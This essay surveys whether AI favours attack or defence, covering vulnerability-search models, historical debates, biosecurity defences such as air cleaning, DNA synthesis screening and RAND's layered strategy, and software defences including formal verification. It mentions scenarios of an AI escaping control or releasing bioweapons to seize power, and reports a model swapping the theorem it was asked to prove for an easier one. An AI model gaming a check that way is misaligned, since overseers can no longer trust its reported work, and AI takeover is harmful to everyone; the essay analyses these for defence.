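The right-hand column of the table matters when one flaw is enough for a catastrophe. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker is more likely than not to find at least one that the defender has missed. Reducing that chance to about 1 per cent would require both sides to find 99.99 per cent.

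The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is questionable, and dropping it usually helps the defender. Two sides that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws. If each side finds half of the 100 flaws, but the defender finds 90 per cent of those the attacker finds, the attacker is left with 5 zero-days instead of 25. Attackers can respond by looking elsewhere. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already concentrate on code they know automated testing has missed.

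The same essay describes AI as moving software from "sparse" to "dense" search. Its author guesses that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In the 100-flaw example, attackers who searched independently and equally well would still find 16 to 21 flaws that the defenders had missed. A high detection rate is therefore good news for defenders only if they search first or if both sides mostly find the same flaws.

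Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. Real programs keep changing, and somebody has to write and install each repair. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between finding and patching flaws while new ones keep arriving. In the model, a balanced division gives the fewest successful attacks and lets the system cope with more attackers before the expected number of attacks grows without limit. An AI that only speeds up discovery could therefore leave defenders with many known flaws unrepaired.

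### Where the pattern breaks down

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this rise and fall. The defender must be able to stop the attack at any point it fully covers. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point, but at some lower level it must leave gaps. The attack must fail if it fails at every point, and must achieve something if it gets through anywhere.

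Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. In a standard model of missiles fired at a ship, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Suppose that P is 90 per cent and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors give one hit on average, and 100 against 100 give ten. The defender would need a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this, but they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think they might eventually fill the space around a target, though they are far from certain.

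They leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest a difference between filters and vaccines as biological defences. A country has a finite number of buildings and could in principle put filters in all of them. There are so many possible pathogens that a programme that makes one vaccine for each may never cover them all, however much it spends.

Equal progress may also help neither side. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a single flaw as a race. If the attacker finds the flaw at an average rate of *a* and the defender finds and repairs it at an average rate of *m*, the attacker wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *m*). Doubling both rates leaves that probability unchanged, so the defender gains only by improving faster than the attacker. In this Stackelberg game, the defender commits to its spending first, knowing that the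 attacker will respond, so good defences can also reduce the effort that the attacker thinks worthwhile.

### Whether the balance ever changes much

In theory, progress could favour either attack or defence, but Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that even technological revolutions have had little effect on the balance. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's people killed in war each year varied greatly but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies replaced swords and horses with tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

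Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier doesn't necessarily give anyone a lasting advantage. He accepts that AI might be different or cross some threshold, but thinks people who predict this need a lot of evidence.

His figures are a weak test of the balance between attack and defence. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) points out in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that the balance depends on which two opponents are fighting, and that strong defences can raise the death toll by making wars longer. Military technology has also shifted the balance at times. Castles protected their owners well until cannon could break down the walls, and the trenches of the First World War were much easier to hold than to capture.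 The death rate may depend less on weapons than on how many losses a society will accept before it stops fighting.

The figures on cyberattacks have a similar problem, because people decide what to put online partly by how well they can protect it. Without modern encryption there would be much less commerce on the internet, but criminals might steal about the same share of it. The rate of loss can therefore stay steady even when the balance shifts a lot, in this case towards defence.

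Temporary shifts in the balance between attack and defence also matter. Annual war deaths have ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people, a hundredfold difference that looks modest on the logarithmic scale of Tabarrok's chart. O'Keefe argues that a brief advantage has often been enough for one state to conquer or destroy another, and a later return to balance did not help the victims. An AI would likewise need an advantage only long enough to take permanent control.

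O'Keefe also doubts that an AI would have to fear its own weapons. His deliberately crude example is an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable, which would threaten people much more than computers. The danger to people would restrain an AI that still needed them to run power stations and repair machines, but Tabarrok's explanation would fail for one that had automated that work.

O'Keefe was less successful in arguing that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on his essay, replied that the peak death rate had risen from one century to the next three times and fallen twice. Five changes are too few to establish a trend when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Grilo also cited Aaron Clauset's 2018 calculation that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become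 a statistically significant trend. O'Keefe said the reply had moved him significantly towards Grilo's position.

Heavy tails are also a problem for Tabarrok. If rare disasters dominate the total, six centuries of records give little information about the worst that can happen, and every surviving record comes from a civilisation that had not been destroyed. Grilo used past war deaths to estimate the annual chance of a war causing human extinction at about 6 in 100 trillion. He warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and it cannot account for a weapon unlike any used before.

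Tabarrok makes a better argument in a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. The relative cost of attack and defence can shift enormously while damage changes very little, because defenders respond. He compares fears about new weapons with predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. Those forecasters projected higher oil prices but ignored the substitutes that higher prices would encourage. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot at an American president, and the Secret Service responded with an armoured car and protective glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers.

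This is a good reason not to assume that a cheap new weapon will lead to destruction. But the argument assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists, and no country has found one for a large nuclear attack. It also works best when one organisation bears the loss and controls the budget, as a navy does. Nobody is in that position for a global pandemic, where protection is a public good. Nielsen's objection about sudden jumps in capability applies here too.

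### What tips the balance for a particular technology

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors that affect whether an AI system mainly threatens or protects society. They illustrate the factors with disinformation, which AI can help people produce and detect.

| Factor | What it covers | Effect on disinformation |
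|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | How many subjects the AI can handle, and how well | Medical knowledge makes false health advice more convincing but also helps detect subtle errors |
| Accessibility and control | Who can use the AI, at what cost, and how precisely they can direct it | Cheap, unrestricted access lets almost anyone run a campaign |
| Adaptability | How easily people can retrain, shrink or repurpose it | Attackers can remove filters, and defenders can update detectors |
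| Proliferation and release | How copies spread and fit into other products | A developer can monitor use of its own service, but not of a model that people have downloaded |
| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and audits | Unusually high volumes of requests can reveal a campaign |
| Social and political context | Regulation, public awareness and international tension | A tense election gives foreign governments more reason to interfere, while labels on AI content help readers judge it |

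The factors affect one another. For example, tight control over access limits both attack and defence however capable the model is, and the easier a model is to modify, the more easily people can remove its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues think that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They do not say how much weight each factor should have, and they leave measurement to future work, so their list can only help organise a judgement about a technology.

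Nearly all of their factors concern the AI itself or how its developer releases it, which is natural in a paper about AI systems. But this means that decisions about AI can affect whether attack or defence gains more, even if nobody invents another defence. A country that relied only on other technologies would give up most of its influence over the outcome.

The balance also depends on whether defenders can use a discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, since developers can repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same of their own field. For example, a paper on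 how to make lies more persuasive might mainly help liars, because human gullibility can't be patched like software.

Skill and motive also affect the balance. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton analyses the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and concludes that any measure of the balance should include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. She also finds that the balance depends heavily on the organisations' skill, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment. Huntley and Shives (2025) report a related argument that attack in cyberspace looks easier than it is because people confuse it with deception, which is easy. For example, tricking an employee into revealing a password is much simpler than keeping a power station out of action.

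Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attack or defence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected arguments about AI and cyberattacks and found no single answer. AI could take over protective tasks that now overwhelm defenders, but it could also concentrate control in a few valuable targets, and organisations that remove manual controls will find it harder to keep working during an attack. The full report, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), adds that scholars appear to lean towards the view that attack has the advantage in cyberspace, but have reached no consensus. For biology, Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

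### Technology and political institutions

Some writers on catastrophic risk think that people who want to speed up defensive technology put too much faith in invention, because peace between states depends mainly on politics. A well-protected country may still have reason to strike first if its rival is more exposed. Defensive tools can also make attack more tempting. A state that expects its anti-missile shield to stop retaliation has less to fear from starting a war, and its rival may build more missiles in response. A state that has immunised its own people can release a pathogen at less risk to itself. Alliances, inspections and treaties may do more to prevent such attacks than better defensive technology.

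*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In this model, a technology that reduces a large advantage for attack without giving defence a large advantage could leave both states worse off. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires large armies and any war is long and destructive.

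These arguments are strongest for rival governments, which can negotiate and usually want to survive. They are much weaker for a cult with an engineered virus or an AI that has escaped control, which may not care about treaties or retaliation. Filters and vaccines would be more useful against them than diplomacy, but institutions still decide whether anybody pays for these defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps companies only if they invest in security. An attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, even where the technology favours defence.

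## Biological defences: air, sensors, vaccines and synthesis screening

Biology is the hardest test of the strong form of the claim, because one failure against a contagious pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can make such a pathogen harder to build. Clean air, masks and early warning can slow its spread, and vaccines can reduce spread and illness.

These defences differ most in how much they require people to know about the pathogen in advance. A filter traps an unknown virus as readily as it traps influenza. An ordinary vaccine works against a particular pathogen, so researchers have to find and study that pathogen before they can make one. In the first weeks of an unknown disease, people would have to rely mainly on clean air, masks, isolation of the sick and the more advanced kinds of genetic sequencing.

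### Clean air and masks

People with an airborne disease breathe out tiny particles that carry the pathogen, and indoors the particles build up. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filters trap the particles. Ultraviolet light damages the pathogen so it can no longer infect anyone. Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so they usually shine across the top of a room or inside air ducts. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, so they could disinfect the air people are breathing. They also produce a little ozone, which irritates the lungs, so the rooms still need some ventilation. These measures do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

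In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of particles depends on how fast clean air arrives. Raising the supply from two to eight room-volumes an hour cuts the concentration to about a quarter, but infections may fall by less. In the Wells–Riley model, the standard one for airborne infection, the chance that a person becomes infected is

1 − e^(−d),

where d is the dose the person inhales, scaled so that a dose of 1 infects about 63 per cent of people. Someone who passes through a room and inhales a dose of 0.1 has a 9.5 per cent chance of infection. A quarter of that dose brings the chance down to 2.5 per cent, which is nearly a fourfold improvement. A child who sits all day near an infected classmate and inhales a dose of 3 has a 95 per cent chance. A quarter of that dose would still infect 53 per cent of such children. Cleaner air therefore helps least where exposure is long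 or the disease is extremely contagious.

People also catch diseases in places without filters or lamps. In the early 1940s, ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia-area schools greatly reduced the spread of measles among pupils. Later trials, in places where children also mixed on school buses and outside school, found much less benefit.

Masks work wherever the wearer goes and against any airborne pathogen, but people have to own them and keep them on. In a randomised trial in about 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent of people, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent. The trial measured the effect of promoting surgical and cloth masks to whole villages. A close-fitting respirator should protect a person who wears it all day much better. Respirators may matter most for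 people who run hospitals, power stations and water supplies, because these services can't close for months as restaurants can.

### Early warning

A country that notices a new disease early can hand out masks and isolate the sick while there are still few cases. Most laboratory tests cannot provide that early warning for an unknown pathogen. PCR, the method used in standard laboratory tests for COVID-19, copies a known genetic sequence that the laboratory has chosen to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so software can search for anything that looks engineered or becomes more common from week to week. Sewage is convenient to sample because it combines material from thousands of people, including those who feel well. Air samplers could serve the same purpose in airports and hospitals.

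Suppose, as an invented example, that infections double every three days and sewage monitoring detects a virus once one person in 1,000 has caught it. If the doubling continued, half the population would have caught it about 27 days later. A method ten times as sensitive would give ten more days of warning. The extra days help only if somebody acts on them. Sewage is also full of unfamiliar genetic material that could set off false alarms.

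Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this kind of monitoring is a high-priority defence (Wiblin, 2026). Engineered pathogens may not match anything in existing databases, so a search for known threats could miss them. He also wants better forensic methods for working out whether someone engineered a pathogen, and who, because a state that expects investigators to identify it has more reason not to attack.

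### Vaccines

The messenger-RNA vaccines used against COVID-19 carry genetic instructions for making one part of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. When a new pathogen appears, a manufacturer can change the instructions and keep the same factory. Design can begin as soon as scientists have sequenced the pathogen, although testing, manufacture and delivery take much longer. Scientists must also find a part of the pathogen that the immune system can usefully attack, and for some diseases they have searched for decades.

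Broad-spectrum vaccines could reduce the delay by protecting against a whole family of viruses before anyone knows which member will cause the next outbreak. Moulange told Wiblin that several such vaccines, including candidates against all influenzas, all coronaviruses and all pox viruses, had reached phase 2 and 3 clinical trials. He suggests giving successful ones to soldiers and essential workers in advance, so that an attacker would know a new virus from one of those families could not bring a country to a halt. The vaccines should work against an unknown virus from a family they target, but not against a pathogen from outside it.

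### Whether the defences could stop measles

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates what several of these measures might achieve together. He is answering a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin suggests that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5.

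The three factors multiply to 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with a reproduction number of about 12 to 18 where nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1. Buterin concludes that such measures would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles", although at exactly 1 an outbreak would hold steady rather than shrink.

The three factors are his rough guesses, and he does not derive them from trials. His calculation also assumes that each measure reaches all transmission, including in homes, on buses and in countries with little money for filters. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor *f* but reaches only a share *c* of it, the overall reduction is

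1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*f*).

| Share of transmission that each measure reaches | Better air | Quick quarantine | Immune boost | All three together | Reproduction number of measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

Measles spreads easily at half coverage and still spreads at 90 per cent. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the gaps in one measure are unrelated to the gaps in another. If all three measures reached the same half of transmission, perhaps in rich and well-run cities, and missed the other half, they would cut total transmission by a factor of only 1.9.

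The field trials suggest that 50 per cent coverage is a more realistic starting point than 100 per cent. The 9 per cent fall in cases in the Bangladeshi villages corresponds to a reduction by a factor of about 1.1, although case counts over a few months are not the same as a reproduction number. The schools near Philadelphia show that a much larger effect is possible where equipment covers most of the places where people infect one another.

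Measles is also a demanding standard. The first strain of COVID-19 had a reproduction number of roughly 2.5, which a combined factor of 2.9 would reduce to about 0.9. If Buterin's factors are right, partial adoption of his measures could therefore have stopped that strain without lockdowns, which is a strong argument for installing them whatever happens with AI.

A reproduction number below 1 limits an outbreak but doesn't prevent one. At 0.9, each person infected at the start leads to about ten cases in total, so an attacker who infected 100,000 people at once would cause about a million infections before the disease died out. Buterin accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He sets a lower standard for defences. They need only make an attack likely to fail at least partly, because that would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He also assumes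 that the attacker does not control the defences and cannot hack them, and says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life.

### How much AI has helped would-be attackers

How strong these defences need to be depends partly on how many people could make a dangerous pathogen with AI's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on beginners, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use the internet without AI models. The models ran without the classifiers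 that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

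One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, suggests that bad advice also contributed. It examined a planning step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, but their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent. The higher figure may overstate the participants' practical ability, since people who planned correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis also found that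 models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with current systems.

Written tests show a wide gap between what AI models know and what beginners can get from them. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22 per cent on average, beginners with AI models 28 per cent, and recent models on their own between 55 and 61 per cent. Beginners often can't tell a good answer from a plausible but wrong one, which protects everybody else for as long as models keep giving wrong answers.

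In his interview with Wiblin, Moulange argues that the attention to beginners has been a mistake because AI gives the most help to people with intermediate skills, such as biologists with a doctorate who lack some of the skills for a particular project. Complete beginners may fail whatever advice they receive, and the most capable state programmes need little advice. He cites tests by Anthropic in which biologists with doctorates gained little from a model released in early 2025, but gained enough from one released later that year to come close to the company's threshold for critical risk. His estimate of a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 is a judgement, though it agrees with a survey of experts.

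AI can also help design viruses. In August 2026 the journal Science published work in which an AI model designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* explains that these viruses infect bacteria and could help researchers develop new treatments. The researchers excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine about security policy, adds that only about 5 per cent of the designs worked, that the working ones were all at least 92 per cent identical to a known virus, and that turning a design into a virus still took a lot of human labour. Its author, who uses such tools to engineer biological molecules, expects the success rate to rise.

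### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers who need a stretch of DNA can order it from a company or print it on a benchtop synthesiser in their own laboratory. The company can check the requested sequence against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Checking DNA orders is unusually informative. The essay in War on the Rocks observes that most other supplies for growing a virus have routine uses in medicine and industry, so an inspector can't tell from them what somebody is making.

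Screening is weaker against unknown pathogens because the software looks for resemblance to known threats and may miss something new. In October 2025, another paper in Science reported that AI tools could redesign some proteins of concern so that screening software failed to flag them in computer tests. According to the Hindustan Times article, the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies had sent out repairs before the paper appeared. Like other software, screening tools will need more repairs as new flaws are found, and somebody will have to pay for them.

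Jason Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that under the voluntary arrangements, careful companies lose time and money by checking orders, while a competitor that skips the checks may win the sale. He therefore wants the government to regulate his industry. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for regulation in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asking for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

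A good screening programme has to cover nearly every supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of discovery. That is a serious risk for an attacker who fears arrest, but discovery is far from certain. The chance would fall sharply if attackers knew which suppliers were careless, so Monrad and colleagues want public information to leave attackers unsure which ones are.

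### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest sequences with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

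The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers to self-certify. The older framework was about to require suppliers to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government had still not issued the promised guidance eleven days before the 13 October deadline. NIST now has to write the new standards, and the policy's duties depend on available funding.

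Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money remain outside the policy. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may screen everybody, but it doesn't have to. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an account in Science, relays the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen, and wanted more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

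Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills had bipartisan support, but neither had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027.

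Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Moulange told Wiblin in January 2026 that the EU's planned Biotech Act included compulsory screening as an option. He also cited an analysis by his own organisation, which found that the benefits of compulsory screening would exceed its costs even if Britain acted alone.

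### RAND's nine layers

Because each of these defences has gaps, many specialists want to combine them. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) recommends nine measures and concludes that no single safeguard would be enough. The report concentrates on disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in a RAND podcast that such disasters have precedents. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, whereas the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years.

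Guerra describes three ways AI can add to the danger: it can make biological weapons easier to acquire, help people get round the controls on materials, or help design a weapon unlike anything in nature. RAND's measures fall into four groups, which suit different attackers.

| Group | Measures | Attackers it is most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access | Three, including safeguards for open-source AI models and controlled access to sensitive AI tools | Lone individuals with little money or expertise |
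| Screening | One, wider checks on the customers and materials involved in making biological weapons | Lone individuals, and small groups that need outside suppliers |
| Deterrence | Three, through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to an outbreak | States and well-funded groups that fear retaliation or failure |
| Detecting misuse | Two, monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments | Capable attackers who have got round the other barriers but leave a suspicious pattern |

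RAND distinguishes mainly between lone individuals and well-funded groups or states. A lack of materials or information may stop a lone individual, while well-funded groups and states are more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. The table extends that reasoning to the other types of attacker. Against attackers who don't fear retaliation, a quick response to an outbreak helps mainly by saving lives.

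Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises the report's message that the risk is potentially catastrophic "yet manageable", provided that governments, scientists and technology companies build the safeguards. Some of these will take years, and several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. At least four of the nine measures are controls on AI itself: three on access and one on monitoring its use. A strategy that relied only on other technologies would give up much of the protection against lone attackers, who are also the hardest to deter.

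### Whether AI makes the danger worse first

AI could also strengthen the defences, for example by speeding up vaccine design. The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this help would not come soon enough. It claims that nobody can currently make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because humanity doesn't know enough biology, and that AI will speed up biology in general, including the dangerous parts. Even if every AI model refused to help with weapons, a malicious scientist could still use what other people had learned.

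If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, the dangerous knowledge would arrive in the 2030s instead of the 2120s, and governments would have much less time to respond. A superintelligent AI might eventually remove the danger, but the essay contends that it could do so only by controlling what people can do. A quick transition from helpful to all-powerful AI would shorten the period of biological danger but leave very little time to make sure the AI was safe.

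The essay dismisses the offence-defence balance, arguing that an ability that rises from zero adds risk whichever side has the advantage. That is true of extinction risk, if the starting point really is zero. But the size of the increase depends on the defences in place when people gain the knowledge. A new pathogen would be much less dangerous in a world with clean indoor air, broad vaccines and constant sequencing. The risk of a pandemic that kills millions without causing extinction is already well above zero, and better medicine could reduce it.

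Several commenters objected that, in the essay, AI speeds up research but not the institutions that manage it. One pointed to software, where defenders with a short head start can fix the flaws a powerful model finds. The comparison is less encouraging for biology, because a company can patch millions of computers overnight, while people have to be vaccinated one at a time and may refuse. Another critic thought the United States had become less able to handle a pandemic since COVID-19, because the public trusts health authorities less and their budgets have shrunk. A third commenter suggested steering AI towards monitoring and other protective uses, which might not solve the problem permanently but could gain a lot of time.

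The essay in War on the Rocks is calmer about the next few years. Its author writes that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent one from scratch, and that making a virus still requires trained hands and specialised supplies. The author therefore considers the near-term danger similar to that of natural pandemics and older biological weapons, and calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the "cornerstone" of defence. The author also doubts that slowing the development of the most advanced chatbots would do much to reduce biological risks. The important design tools are smaller, specialised models that cost far less to build, so controls on the largest AI companies would miss them.

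The two essays disagree less than their tone suggests, because one is about extinction and the other is about the next few years. Working designs stayed within 8 per cent of known viruses, which supports the calmer view of current tools. That result is less reassuring about future tools, and even a small change to a known virus can defeat a drug or vaccine. Defences against known viruses would therefore need to be broad, which favours filters, respirators and vaccines that cover whole virus families over a separate stockpile for each disease.

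The calmer view doesn't cover mirror bacteria, because they are not variants of any known virus. Moulange told Wiblin that scientists currently think mirror bacteria are at least ten years away, but that some leading biologists worry AI could shorten that time.

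## Defences for software and for public information

Programmers can permanently remove a weakness by rewriting the code that attackers exploit, whereas vaccine makers have to work with the immune systems people already have. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists this control over the code among nine arguments that defence has the advantage in cyberspace, but it also lists nine that attack does.

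### How the main software defences work

Many serious flaws are memory errors. Suppose a program written in the language C reserves space for 100 characters and never checks how many arrive. An attacker who sends 200 characters can overwrite whatever the computer stores next to that space, which may include the address of the next instructions to run. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this in ordinary code, by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when the error occurs. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the flaws in its Android operating system in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after its engineers began writing most new code in such languages. A memory-safe program can still contain other flaws, such as one that shows a customer's records to another customer.

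Isolation limits the damage from the flaws that remain. A program that displays documents does not need passwords or the network, so the operating system can run it in a "sandbox" without access to either. An attacker who takes over the program then needs a second flaw, in the sandbox, to get further. In *Vitalik*, an essay on the future of secure code, Buterin (2026) expects software to divide into a small secure core, such as the central part of an operating system, and a much larger outer region of unreliable programs that run in sandboxes.

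Automated tools look for flaws in software before attackers do. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzing works badly when inputs have to follow complicated rules, because random changes nearly always break those rules. An AI model can read the code, work out the rules and write an input that reaches the weak point.

All of this software runs on chips, which a manufacturer or a spy could have altered. IRIS, a project Buterin recommends, uses infrared light to look through the silicon of a finished chip, so that the owner can compare its layout with the published design. The method can't resolve the smallest features. Even a chip that matches its design may leak secrets, because its power use varies slightly with the data it handles. Someone nearby who records enough of these variations can work out an encryption key.

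### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification covers every input to a program, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. An engineer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code should do, and then a mathematical proof that the code always meets it. A simple, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took around 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calls formal verification a fringe pursuit that AI will bring into the mainstream. AI is unusually well suited to it because a checker rejects any wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But a person still has to read the statement that the AI proved. Buterin reports that a model he was using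 once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with one that made its work easier.

A small verified program shows why the statement matters so much. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes a proof about data compression in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The requirement is that anyone who compresses data and then decompresses it gets the original back:

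decompress(compress(data)) = data.

The theorem holds at every compression level for data smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes). The plain-English requirement has no size limit, but a user who compressed a larger file would have no guarantee.

The equation also omits things that a user would want. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The more serious omission for security is that the equation covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker would build a malformed file and send it to the decompressor, and this theorem doesn't rule out a crash. Engineers can prove further theorems about speed, memory use and malformed files, but they must first think of the properties to prove.

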